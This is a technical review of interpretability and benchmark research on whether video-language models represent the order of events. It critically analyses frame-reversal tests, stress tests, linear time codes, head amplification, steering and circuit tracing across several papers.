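Zhang and colleagues applied the logit lens to one fixed patch position in each frame of a clip in which a person stands up. The patch decodes to words like "sitting" in the early frames and words like "standing" in the later ones. In the first version of the paper, they took this as evidence of "strong capabilities in capturing temporal dynamics". In the revision, they call the same pattern a frame-by-frame description that lags behind the picture.

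Under both readings, the words would appear in the opposite order if the clip ran backwards, so their order can't show which reading is correct. But the readings make different predictions for a frame that shows the person halfway out of the chair. If the model tracks the movement, this frame should decode differently after seated frames than after standing ones, whereas the earlier frames should make no difference if the model describes each frame separately.

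The lag fits neither reading perfectly. If the model described each frame separately, the word would change as soon as the picture did. The delay could mean that the patch still carries information from earlier frames, which the causal mask allows, but keeping an old state isn't the same as representing that it has changed. The delay could also occur because a person who is starting to rise still looks seated.

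### What reversing the frames can show

Zhang and colleagues changed the order of the frames and counted how many previously correct answers stayed correct. When they reversed the frames, 54.4% of these answers stayed correct in LLaVA-OneVision and 79.4% in Qwen2.5-VL. Shuffling the frames or swapping neighbouring ones made the models lose fewer correct answers.

We would expect this ranking if the answers depend on frame order. Four frames contain six pairs. Reversal inverts the order of all six, a random shuffle inverts three on average, and swapping two neighbours inverts only one. If jumbled input merely disrupted the models, shuffling should do at least as much harm as reversal.

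The size of the drop is harder to interpret because, as in the experiment by Shi and colleagues, reversing a clip can change the correct answer. Suppose reversal changes the correct answer to 40 of 100 questions. A model that follows the order perfectly will keep only 60 of its original answers, while a model that ignores order will keep all 100. Qwen2.5-VL's 79.4% could therefore mean that it is less sensitive to order than LLaVA-OneVision, not that it understands the clips better.

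A model can also respond to reversal without representing a sequence. Suppose a clip has two frames of a seated person followed by two of a standing person, and the model adds up the states in the frames, weighting them 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in order. "Standing" scores 0.7 and "sitting" scores 0.3. Reversing the frames swaps the scores, so the model correctly changes its answer from "stood up" to "sat down" without comparing any frames. This would explain the drop under reversal even if the models add up the states in individual frames, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. Giving later frames more weight is plausible because Shi and colleagues found that much of the information gathers in the last frame.

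*RESUME* (2026) shows how far a comparison of the two ends of a clip can go. It applies three probes to visual features from SigLIP and Qwen2.5-VL. The first averages the frames, so its score is exactly the same for a clip and its reversal. The second adds up the differences between neighbouring frames, which cancel out except at the ends:

(x₂ − x₁) + (x₃ − x₂) + (x₄ − x₃) = x₄ − x₁

Reversing the video changed this probe's top choice in 68–71% of clips, and changed the top choice of a third probe, which also takes into account when each change occurs, in 75–86%. Most of the sensitivity to reversal can therefore come from the first and last frames alone.

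A better test is whether the model switches to the new correct answer when the clip is reversed. *ORDO* (2026) measures this on 457 questions from TOMATO for which reversal changes the correct answer, for example from "accelerating" to "decelerating". Two base models chose the new answer for only 19.9% and 25.8% of the reversed clips. After training that made the correct answer depend on frame order, they chose it for 54.5% and 47.3%. These questions are also harder to answer from just the start and end of the clip, because a ball that speeds up and one that slows down can start and finish in the same places.

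The training improved accuracy on TOMATO almost entirely by helping the models use the order of the frames. Shuffling or reversing the test frames lowered the base models' accuracy by about 9 points and the trained models' accuracy by 24 to 30 points, which left the trained models within 2.3 points of the base models. The training did not change the vision encoder, so the gain must come from better use of the information the encoder already supplied.

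On many other tests, frame order hardly matters. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) tests Qwen3-VL-8B on 105 questions about CLEVRER, a set of synthetic clips of colliding objects. The model answered 37.1% correctly with the frames in order, 40.0% with them shuffled, and 17.1% with no frames at all. It clearly used the frames, but it gained no measurable advantage from their order. Of 41 comparisons on synthetic and real videos, 38 were consistent with no advantage from the correct order. However, the samples are small, and a model can have similar total scores in both conditions while doing better on some questions and worse on others.

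*Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) goes further and treats such a result as "definitive evidence" that a model represents a video as a "bag of frames". When the researchers shuffled the frames, Qwen3-VL's score on one set of clips went from 0.551 to 0.554. But one frame of a face is often enough to recognise an emotion, so a model could represent the order and not use it for this task. Smaller systems built for the task lost far more accuracy when the frames were shuffled. This shows that order affects those systems, but it doesn't show that recognising emotions requires it.

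How much frame order affects a model's performance can depend on the benchmark. *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compares forward, reversed and shuffled clips on eight benchmarks, using LLaVA-OneVision, LLaVA-Video and Qwen2.5-VL. Order mattered much more on Vinoground, TempCompass and TVBench than on VITATECS, where it hardly mattered.

### Combining what different frames show

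To represent a sequence, a model must combine information from different frames. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* tests this by spreading each picture over several frames. The researchers made four copies of each frame and covered 75% of every copy with black vertical strips, leaving a different quarter visible each time. They played the clip at 96 frames per second instead of 24, fast enough for people to fuse the quarters into one picture. The models answered multiple-choice questions about the clips and could choose "Cannot determine from the video".

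In a second test, the researchers cut a still image into four quarters and showed them either one after another as a video or together as a 2 × 2 grid. The models needed more than one quarter to answer the questions, which asked them, for instance, to name two animals in different corners or to read a word that ran across the middle. The table gives accuracy in percent on both tests. For the strips, it uses the questions about time.

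| Model | Normal clip | Clip in strips | Quarters in sequence | Quarters in a grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95 | 92 | 84 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74 | 8 | 40 | 76 |
| GPT-5-nano | 57 | 19 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 45 | 6 | 6 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54 | 6 | 4 | 48 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 49 |

The researchers also varied the number, width and direction of the strips and the number of copies, using 25 videos for each of seven settings. The three open-weight models averaged 0 to 12%. People scored 80 to 100% with vertical strips but 20% in the one setting with horizontal strips, so that setting provides little evidence about the models.

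The strip test results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the models may never have received a complete picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro sampled 24 frames per second from a clip that now ran at 96, so it received one frame in four. If the strips followed a fixed cycle, every frame it received showed the same quarter of the picture. Sampling at this rate could therefore cause the failure, although the researchers cite Gemini's frame rate as evidence that sampling isn't the whole explanation. The open-weight models received 64 frames spread over the clip, so the pieces they saw came from different moments and wouldn't fit together.

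The scores are also suspiciously low. Even without the option to abstain, the three open-weight models scored only 2 to 6% on the questions about time. These questions come from NExT-QA, which offers five answers to each, so guessing would give 20%. A model that couldn't see the scene should still do better than 6%, which suggests unusable replies or a strong bias toward certain wrong answers.

The test with quarters is more convincing because it uses only four frames and the grid contains the same evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36 points lower when the quarters came in sequence, and the open-weight models almost always failed. These models are evidently poor at assembling one picture from pieces shown at different times. But the order of the quarters does not affect the answer, so neither passing nor failing the test shows whether a model represents the order of events.

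The vision encoder explains part of the failure in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It merges neighbouring frames in pairs, using nearly identical filters for the two frames, so the result is close to an average. Attention did not cross from one pair to the next in any of the encoder's 32 layers, so the language model has to combine the pairs. When the left half of a drawing was in one pair and the right half in the next, the model counted the objects and described their positions correctly, but it could not follow a line that crossed between the halves, even when the line was 10 pixels wide. The model gave the same answers in all five runs, so these results amount to one trial per condition.

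In this failure, the language model handles the video like a collection of frames, in that it can combine objects it has already recognised in different frames but not finer details that make sense only together.

### Events in an unexpected order

REVEAL also contains clips that violate expectations about time. One reversed clip shows a candle rebuilding itself, but the model describes it as melting. Another shows water being poured in reverse, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-nano report nothing unusual.

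Each model's score combines all temporal anomalies, including shuffled stretches and missing segments. The models described each clip and answered one general and one specific question about anomalies, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether they had noticed the change. Partial detection counted as correct. For comparison, the researchers inserted visual anomalies such as a strange colour or a floating object. In a separate test, the models had to identify the first action, the last action or the full order in cooking videos whose steps had been rearranged. The table gives accuracy in percent.

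| Model | Visual anomalies | Temporal anomalies | Reordered cooking steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 93.0 | 97.0 | 94.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.3 | 30.6 | 69.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5 | 15.7 | – |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.8 | 9.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 68.4 | 3.1 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 56.2 | 2.8 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 28.1 | 2.4 | 13.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.3 | 2.9 | 20.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 32.5 | 3.7 | 17.2 |

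Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters nearly tripled Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on visual anomalies but left its accuracy on temporal ones unchanged. Some of the failures may be less serious than they look, because edited videos are full of cuts and a model could detect that eight seconds are missing without classifying the gap as an anomaly. Reversed pouring is a clearer test, because water doesn't rise out of a cup in ordinary footage.

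The cooking test separates a model's use of the video from its bias towards the usual order of the recipe. All four open-weight models scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. If their errors were random, about a third would match the usual order, but 63 to 70% did, counting tests with blank and unrelated videos. The models therefore favour the usual order, which can hide any information they have about the actual order in the video. This is compatible with the view that information about order is present in the model and then lost.

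Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 69.1% shows that a model can often report events that go against expectation. But a model can identify the first and last actions from the ends of the clip, so only the questions about the full order require it to represent a sequence. Also, 68% of Gemini's errors followed the usual recipe.

### Linear codes for place and time

The best case for an explicit representation of order comes from *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, in which Kang, Chen and colleagues looked for one in the words of the question. They began with still images in 11 models. They placed pictures of objects in each cell of a 4 × 4 grid, asked a question that named the object, and recorded the hidden state at the name. From these states they computed a code for each cell:

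code for a cell = average over objects of (state with the object in that cell − average state over all cells)

The subtraction removes the part of the state at "cup" that is the same wherever the cup is, and averaging over objects keeps what a cup and a dog in the same place share. Suppose there are only two cells, and the state at "cup" is (5, 1) when the cup is on the left and (3, 1) when it is on the right. The average is (4, 1), so the cup contributes (1, 0) to the code for "left". If a dog contributes (1, 0.4), the code is the average of the two contributions, (1, 0.2).

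To find out where models use this information, the researchers ran them on photographs and their mirror images and swapped hidden states between the two runs, one layer at a time. Swapping the hidden states of the image patches strongly affected "left" and "right" answers in early layers, and swapping those of all the text did so in later layers. Swapping only those of the object names affected the answers in a narrow band of middle layers. The names therefore seem to hold the objects' locations for a few layers as that information passes from the image to the answer.

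The researchers then edited the name's hidden state directly:

new state = h + code for a cell − code for the mirrored cell

When the codes were chosen to oppose the model's original belief, the edit reversed its preference between "left" and "right" in a median of 64.6% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length. The codes clearly influence the answer, but the researchers scaled each one to five times the length of the hidden state and took the results from the three layers where the codes worked best. The 64.6% therefore shows how often a very strong edit can change the answer and doesn't measure how much a model normally relies on the codes.

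The researchers used synthetic video clips of eight frames and computed a code for each frame instead of each cell. They found such codes in LLaVA-Video, VideoLLaMA3 and Qwen2.5-VL. In LLaVA-Video, the state for the word "before" was closer to the codes for early frames than the state for "after" was. In questions about real videos, adding the code for a late frame to an object's name shifted the answer towards "after", and adding the code for an early frame shifted it towards "before". The directions for space and time were also well separated in a small test, so the time code isn't just a location code.

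The evidence for time codes is weaker than the evidence for spatial codes. The time codes come from only five pairs of objects, and swapping hidden states between forward and reversed videos gave noisier results. The codes are also unevenly spaced, with those for the last frame or frames far from the rest. Kang and colleagues suggest that many training questions can be answered from the last frame. If so, part of the time code may separate "at the end" from "earlier", which would be enough for a model that relies mostly on the last frame.

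### From the position of a frame to a change

A time code works like a date. If "cup" carries the code for frame 2 and "plate" the code for frame 6, the model can compare the codes and answer that the cup appeared first. Kang and colleagues tested only questions about when something appears. A person who stands up is visible in every frame, so a time code attached to "person" would not capture the change. The model would need to link "sitting" to the early frames and "standing" to the late ones.

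An experiment with images suggests that the hidden states at words like "sitting" and "standing" may carry the time when each state occurs. It used pairs of images with two objects in the same places but with their colours exchanged. In the middle layers, swapping the hidden states at the colour words changed the answers much more than swapping those at other words. The hidden state at a word like "red" can evidently carry the place where red appears. The same experiment with "sitting" and "standing", using a clip and its reversal, would show whether words for states can also carry a time. If they can, the model has enough information to infer that someone stood up, even without a separate representation of the movement.

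Position codes alone can't give a model a representation of a sequence of events. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* identifies three things that influence which direction a model reports for a reversed clip: the usual course of the event, the position codes, and the visual sequence itself. It concludes that a model can take the order from the position codes rather than from what the frames show. A model may therefore represent frame 3 as coming before frame 4 without having compared what they show. The paper also finds that models don't use position codes to judge playback speed.

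A collection of frames, each marked with its time, would explain much of the evidence. It would let a model identify which object appeared first and respond to reversal, but it wouldn't help the model follow a line from one frame to the next. But it doesn't explain the large losses in Kim and colleagues' cross-frame knockout, which blocked attention between frames. The question tokens could still attend to every frame at its normal position, so the knockout should have done little harm if they only had to collect the state and time of each frame. At least in models trained on video, some of the comparison must happen among the frames' own tokens.

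Most current open-weight models seem to make that comparison only crudely. To recognise that something is speeding up, a model must compare one change with another, and *ORDO*'s base models rarely gave the right answer for reversed clips of this kind before the extra training. One of these models, Molmo2-8B, encodes every frame separately. A linear probe at its last token could distinguish speeding up from slowing down with at most 66% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

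## What locating a concept in certain layers allows one to explain and change

If a model's concepts of objects and actions form in the middle-to-late layers, the right change to those layers should improve its answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this in the March 2026 revision of their paper. They selected attention heads that draw on many frames, amplified them in one group of layers at a time, and counted how many questions about time the model then answered correctly. They report gains in every model they tested and write that the gains validate their analysis.

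The gains can do that only if they are larger than chance would produce and the same kind of change works less well elsewhere in the network.

### Selecting and amplifying heads

The researchers compute three numbers for each head from its attention weights:

video attention ratio = attention to video tokens / attention to all tokens

effective number of frames = 1 / (sum of the squared frame shares)

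temporal spread = √(sum over frames of share × (frame's time − average time)²)

A frame's share is the fraction of the head's attention to the video that goes to that frame. Time runs from 0 at the first frame to 1 at the last. If a clip has three frames and a head gives them shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the effective number of frames is 1/0.375, or 2.67, and the spread is 0.41. If the same shares fell on three neighbouring frames out of 16, the effective number would still be 2.67, but the spread would be only 0.06.

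A head counts as temporal if its video attention ratio is at least 0.1, its effective number of frames is at least 2 and its spread is at least 0.8. The spread threshold can't be right as printed, because no head can have a spread above 0.5, the value when half the attention goes to the first frame and half to the last. The researchers mention calibrating by percentiles, so 0.8 may mean the 80th percentile.

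The first threshold is loose, since a head can put 90% of its attention on text and still pass. None of the three numbers depends on the order of the frames, because reversing the shares leaves them unchanged. A head that averages all 16 frames evenly discards their order, yet it gets the highest possible effective number of frames. "Temporal" therefore describes how widely a head's attention spreads across the video, not whether the head distinguishes before from after.

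The researchers amplify the selected heads by multiplying each head's output by a constant λ. With λ at 1.5, an output of (2, 1) becomes (3, 1.5). This doesn't change the head's own attention weights, but it strengthens everything the head passes on, including any information from the text.

### The scores on TempCompass

The table shows accuracy in percent on TempCompass, first with 16 frames and then with 32.

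| Layers amplified | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-OneVision, video-trained | LLaVA-OneVision, image-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6 / 74.6 | 72.2 / 72.2 | 63.6 / 63.6 |
| 0–5 | 73.6 / 74.2 | 72.0 / 71.4 | 63.8 / 63.6 |
| 5–10 | 73.4 / 74.4 | 72.2 / 72.4 | 63.6 / 63.8 |
| 10–15 | 73.2 / 74.2 | 72.4 / 72.2 | 63.2 / 63.8 |
| 15–20 | 73.4 / 74.8 | 71.8 / 72.2 | 62.6 / 63.2 |
| 20–25 | 76.0 / 75.4 | 72.2 / 72.6 | 62.8 / 62.6 |
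| 25–30 | 74.0 / 75.0 | 73.0 / 72.2 | 63.0 / 63.2 |

Amplifying layers 20–25 raises Qwen2.5-VL's score from 73.6 to 76.0, the 2.4-point gain reported in the paper's abstract. The video-trained LLaVA-OneVision gains at most 0.8 points (the paper prints 1.0, but 73.0 − 72.2 is 0.8). The image-trained version loses 0.4 to 1.0 points in all four tests on layers 20–30, and its best result in any layers is a 0.2-point gain in the early ones. These losses contradict the paper's claim that all models gain, at least for the layers where its analysis predicts gains. The twelve results for layers 20–30 average a gain of 0.2 points, or zero if the 2.4-point gain is excluded.

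The researchers chose their thresholds on separate development questions, but they identified the best window of layers from the TempCompass scores. When someone picks the highest of many noisy scores, part of its lead is usually luck. They could have used semantic tracing to choose the window in advance. In LLaVA-OneVision, it points to layers 20–25, where amplification with 16 frames changed nothing. The gain of 0.8 came from the next window, which covers at most three layers because the model has only 28.

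Every score in the table is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests that each is based on about 500 questions. A gain of 2.4 points would then be a net gain of about 12 correct answers. If amplification corrected 12 answers and spoiled none, chance could hardly explain the gain. If it corrected 40 and spoiled 28, random changes would produce a difference at least this large about 18% of the time. This gain is also the best of 36 results, which makes chance a more likely explanation.

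A comparison of different heads in Qwen2.5-VL is more favourable. Amplifying random heads lowered both scores by 0.4 points, and amplifying heads chosen by only two of the three criteria changed the scores by at most 0.5. Amplifying heads that met all three raised the scores to 75.2 and 75.5, so the choice of heads probably matters in this model. But the main table gives 76.0 rather than 75.2 for what seems to be the same test with 16 frames, and this 0.8-point discrepancy is as large as the best gain in LLaVA-OneVision.

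It's also unclear why amplification would help at this depth. When Shi and colleagues removed all frames from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-VL onwards, accuracy hardly changed, so the model normally needs little from the video tokens in layers 20–25. The amplified heads might use information that the model usually neglects in these layers, or they might help through the text they attend to. A corrected answer also may not show that the model understood the video. In one published example, the amplified model was asked how the camera moves around an aircraft carrier. It chose the right option, "counterclockwise", but explained that the carrier itself was moving counterclockwise.

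### Rescaling the directions in which frames differ

In *SPOD* (November 2026), Lin, Fang and colleagues report much larger gains from a different fix. Like Shin and colleagues, who re-inject the difference between a clip and its reversal, they assume that the model has information about time but underuses it. Their method needs no reversed clip and slows the model only slightly, from 12.9 to 12.1 tokens per second.

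It begins by giving each frame a weight. In layers 8–16 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the method averages the hidden states of each frame's tokens and compares every frame with every other by cosine similarity. Each frame's score is the variance of its similarities, so a frame that resembles some frames closely and others hardly at all scores high, since it may mark a change of scene. Softmax turns the scores into weights, which the method then averages with the attention each frame receives from the text. If a salient frame scores 0.028 and a static one 0.010, their softmax weights differ by less than 2%, so this step has little effect unless the researchers rescale the scores first.

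At layer 22, the method subtracts each frame's average state from the next one's, multiplies each difference by the frame's weight, and finds the four directions that capture most of the variation in these differences. These span the "temporal" part of the space. Four more directions come from the hidden states of the text, after removal of anything that lies in the temporal part, and span what the researchers call the "prior" part. They then change the hidden state at the final layer:

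new state = 1.2 × temporal part + 0.5 × prior part + the rest

If the three parts have lengths 1, 4 and 2, the new lengths are 1.2, 2 and 2. Most of the change in this example comes from shrinking the prior part.

The table shows overall scores before and after. VidHalluc and EventHallusion test for hallucinations, here meaning statements about events or scenes that the video doesn't support. VideoMMMU tests what a model learns from instructional videos.

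| Benchmark | VideoLLaMA2-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Video-LLaVA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VidHalluc | 68.5 → 76.6 | 64.2 → 73.5 | 50.8 → 63.6 |
| EventHallusion | 49.0 → 67.9 | 69.8 → 77.8 | 46.7 → 78.6 |
| VideoMMMU | 44.7 → 48.6 | 47.4 → 54.3 | 36.1 → 38.6 |

These gains are far too large to be noise in one or two results, but they may not come from better use of time. Much of Video-LLaVA's improvement on EventHallusion comes from questions with misleading content, where its score rose from 41.2 to 91.0. DINO-HEAL, a competing method that only gives more weight to visually prominent patches, raised the same score to 79.4.

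The labels for the two kinds of directions are also doubtful. Reversing the frames flips the sign of every difference but leaves the directions nearly the same, so the temporal part captures that frames differ but little about their order. The prior part, which the researchers describe as mostly static visual content, comes entirely from text tokens, including those of the question. Amplifying and shrinking the same number of random directions would be a useful control.

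Lin and colleagues compared settings on VidHalluc itself, so the choice of 1.2 and 0.5 has the same problem as the choice of layers 20–25. On the task of putting scenes in order, amplifying the temporal part alone added 2.5 points and shrinking the prior part alone added 0.6, but doing both added 9.1. This is puzzling because only a rescaling and the output matrix remain at the final layer, so the two changes to each word's score should roughly add up. Accuracy can still rise by more than the sum of the separate gains if many answers change only when both adjustments are made, but a gain about three times that sum is large enough that the comparison is worth repeating on other questions.

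In the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, the method improved scene ordering by only 1.7 points, from 84.0 to 85.7. The larger model had less room to improve, but the method also corrected a smaller share of its errors, about 10% compared with 22% in the 7-billion-parameter model.

*SPOD* is hard to use as evidence of where the model represents events, because it looks for distinctive frames in layers 8–16, takes its directions from layer 22 and makes its edit at the last layer. A gain shows that the combination works, but doesn't single out any of these layers.

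### What would count as a circuit

Zhang and colleagues use the term "circuit" for both their token ablation and their semantic tracing. In the strict sense, a circuit consists of named components, such as particular attention heads, and the connections between them. Experiments then have to show that the circuit is necessary and sufficient for an ability. It is necessary if disabling it destroys the ability while disabling equally many other components does not. It is sufficient if the ability survives when everything outside the circuit is disabled.

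A circuit for recognizing that a person is standing up might include an attention head that copies "sitting" from the early frames to the same patches in later ones, a component that responds when "sitting" and "standing" are both present in those patches, and a head that carries the result to the question's words. Each would be in a particular layer, but knowing only a range of layers wouldn't identify any of them. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) makes the related point that finding individual components that affect a task doesn't automatically show how they are connected.

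The list of temporal heads is a step in this direction because it identifies components, but it doesn't show how they connect. Amplifying the heads also doesn't test whether they are necessary or sufficient, since an amplified head can change an answer even if the model doesn't normally need it. It would be more informative to disable these heads and compare the drop in performance on questions about order with the drop from disabling random heads.

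Kim and colleagues tested whether the route through the early-to-middle layers is sufficient by keeping only that route, and the model remained accurate. But the route connects whole groups of tokens over ranges of layers, with hundreds of heads in each range, and doesn't show what any head computes.

### Tracing features through a single-image model

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to trace strict circuits in a model that accepts pictures. It uses transcoders to break the feed-forward updates of Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, into features.

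A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the vector it receives. A transcoder receives the input of a feed-forward step and learns to produce that step's output, so its features describe what the layer does to a vector and not just what the vector contains:

features z = the 48 largest entries of ReLU(W₁x + b₁), with all others set to 0

feed-forward output ≈ W₂z + b₂

Here x is the input, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each layer's transcoder has about 164,000 features, and at most 48 are active at any position. The researchers replace every feed-forward step with its transcoder and keep the remaining error as a separate term.

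They then draw an attribution graph for one image and one prompt. Its nodes are input tokens, active features and possible next words, and each link has a strength:

contribution of s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

Suppose a feature for round planets has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature for Mars, and a feature for blue surfaces has an activation of 2 and a weight of −0.25 to the same Mars feature. They contribute 1.5 and −0.5, so the Mars feature receives 1.0. The contributions add up exactly because the researchers freeze all attention weights and other nonlinear steps at their values for this input. People then inspect the images and texts that activate each feature most and merge features with similar roles, which leaves a circuit with a handful of nodes.

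In one test, the model saw a picture of Mars and had to complete "This is the planet". The researchers suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and switched on those they had found in a graph for Earth. The later features and the answer changed to Earth. This intervention is more specific than replacing all the object's tokens because it tests a claim about particular features. The researchers ran their interventions on the version of the model with transcoders, so the original model could behave differently where the transcoders approximate it badly.

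Their results agree only partly with late formation. Features that respond both to a thing's appearance and to words for it appear mostly from about layer 20, 59% of the way through the model. But the picture of Mars also activated features for space shuttles in lower layers, though it showed no shuttle, and a picture of an unfinished sum already activated features for numerals in low layers.

Such a graph can help explain why a model said that a six-fingered hand had five fingers. The model was given the image and the prompt "The number of fingers in the image is", and it answered five. The supplement to *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* reports that "6" scored no higher than unrelated digits such as 7 or 1, and that the graph contained no feature for six things. A direct path ran from the image through a visual feature for hands and features for the number five to the answer.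 On this account, the model recognised a hand and produced the number associated with hands, rather than counting the fingers incorrectly. Knowing the layer where "hand" becomes decodable would not have revealed this.

The missing feature for six is the weaker half of the explanation, because the transcoder might have failed to learn one, or the information might be in the error term. The main paper also describes the case slightly differently, with features for six present but suppressed. If a feature for six appeared for a picture of six pencils, its absence for the picture of the hand would be much stronger evidence.

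Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, trained their own transcoders on the same model and compared them with sparse autoencoders. They ranked image patches by their contribution to a word in a caption and removed the top ten. In the examples they show, the patches picked out by the transcoders matched the word better, and removing them lowered the word's probability more. As a control, they paired questions like "What is 20 + 30?" with irrelevant pictures. Removing the top patches then had almost no effect, which suggests that the method doesn't attribute every output to the image.

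They also tested whether the shape of a graph could reveal a hallucination. For 150 answers, 100 of which GPT-5 judged to be hallucinated, they measured five properties, such as how far apart the connected tokens were and how evenly the features were active. A simple classifier reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.68. Their random classifier scored 0.55 instead of the expected 0.5, so results from a sample of this size are fairly noisy. The average differences were also small (a token distance of 64.5 for hallucinated answers and 69.6 for correct ones). These results suggest that circuits differ between right and wrong answers, but they don't explain any particular error.

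Only 4 of 40,960 features were active for a single vocabulary entry, and about half were active for 21 to 100. Requiring a single entry is a strict test, because a feature for dogs would fail it by responding to both "dog" and "puppy", but the results still mean that naming features involves judgement.

Neither study used video, and their methods will be hard to apply to it. An image takes 256 tokens in Gemma 3, so eight frames would take 2,048. Yang and colleagues needed 20 minutes on one H100 processor to compute the graph for a single image, and about 20 hours to work out when the graph's roughly 1,000 features were active. They also report that many near-identical visual features fire at once, and several similar frames would probably make this worse.

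A deeper difficulty is that a graph with frozen attention can show what passed between two frames, but not why the model connected them. This matters for video because Kim and colleagues found that models combine frames through attention, so the most interesting step may be how a patch in frame 5 selects the relevant patches in frame 2.

### Whether a successful edit confirms a location

Even a large and reliable gain in layers 20–25 might not show that these layers are where the model represents events. This argument comes from research on text models. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether knowing which layer stores a fact helps researchers choose which layer to edit when they want to change that fact.

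They located facts with causal tracing in GPT-J, a 28-layer model. For example, a model completing "The Space Needle is in the city of" gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the subject lowers this to 0.001. Copying in the feed-forward outputs of a few neighbouring layers from the normal run restores part of the probability. The tracing effect is the size of this recovery. To change facts, the researchers mainly used ROME, which rewrites the weights of one feed-forward layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer.

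Across 652 facts, success at editing layer 6 had a slightly negative correlation with the tracing effect there (−0.13), and in most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation in editing success, and it did best when the edit had to work on the same noisy input that tracing uses. ROME's average scores are above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation to predict, but the results with other methods and goals suggest that this is probably not the only reason tracing predicts so little.

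They attribute this to the way a transformer builds up information over many layers, which lets a strong edit in one layer override what others contribute. They don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong, since it measures where information is carried in a normal run, while an edit tests where a change can take effect.

Wang and Veitch (2025) took the argument further in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, starting from a result that looked like strong evidence for location. In the text model Alpaca-7B, probes had identified 16 of 1,024 attention heads as representing truthfulness. Adding a simple vector to the output of these heads made answers more truthful, while adding one to random heads mostly did not. Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, random heads often worked as well as the selected ones, and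 both came close to the results of training the whole model. When they edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, five were each enough on their own, and none of the five had scored well with the probes.

This weakens the control with random heads in Qwen2.5-VL. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the output of every selected head by the same constant, which may suit some heads better than others. To support locating the concept in layers 20–25, they would have to find the best edit for each window of layers and show that the one for layers 20–25 still works best.

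The selected heads kept a slight advantage when Wang and Veitch scored the probabilities of fixed answers rather than the text the model wrote. Locating knowledge can also help predict which layers to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied text models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, tracing and editing success varied almost identically across layers, with a correlation of 0.98. In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing had marked.

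*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing layers chosen by causal tracing with editing the last three layers in Gemma 3, a model that accepts images. Editing the traced layers gave a higher basic success rate (95.2% against 94.8%) and a higher score on a finer test of whether the edit generalised (75.0 against 70.9), but a lower score on a finer test of whether other knowledge stayed intact (17.4 against 19.8). Choosing the layers by tracing was therefore somewhat useful but far from decisive.

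### Reading in one layer and changing in another

Steering, which adds a vector to a model's hidden states to push it towards a concept, allows a more direct comparison with semantic tracing. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) steered LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which belongs to the model family in which an object's patches decode to its name in layers 25–30. For each of 50 random pairs of object classes, they averaged the image tokens' hidden states for each class, took the difference between the averages, and added it to all the image tokens of a new picture. When they steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic outdoors.

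The edits worked best in the early-to-middle layers and became weaker with depth. If the patches acquired the concept behind the answer in the late layers, replacing it with another should have worked well there. The researchers suggest that the model has stopped using the image tokens by then. They found that deleting these tokens after layer 12 of 32 had little effect on the coherence of a description. Coherence is a lenient measure, because a fluent description can be wrong. This may be why Ghosh and colleagues, who compared the meaning of captions, found that models needed the image tokens for more layers.

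Rajaram and colleagues also built steering vectors from the output matrix, which the logit lens uses to decode patches, but these vectors worked no better than random ones. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) similarly describes a lens based on the input word table that can decode concepts from image tokens but is very poor at changing them. So a direction that lets an experimenter decode "towel" need not be the one that affects the rest of the model.

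*Through the LENS* (2026) reports that late steering also had little effect in two other models when only the image tokens were changed, at layer 27 of Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 29 of LLaVA-1.5. The proposed reason is again that the information had already moved to other tokens. Conversely, steering can work in text models even when the answer is hard to decode. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that adding a vector at layer 4 of a Llama model made it name the capitals of countries with 88% accuracy, although the logit lens showed the right answer among its top ten words in at most 5.6% of cases at any layer.

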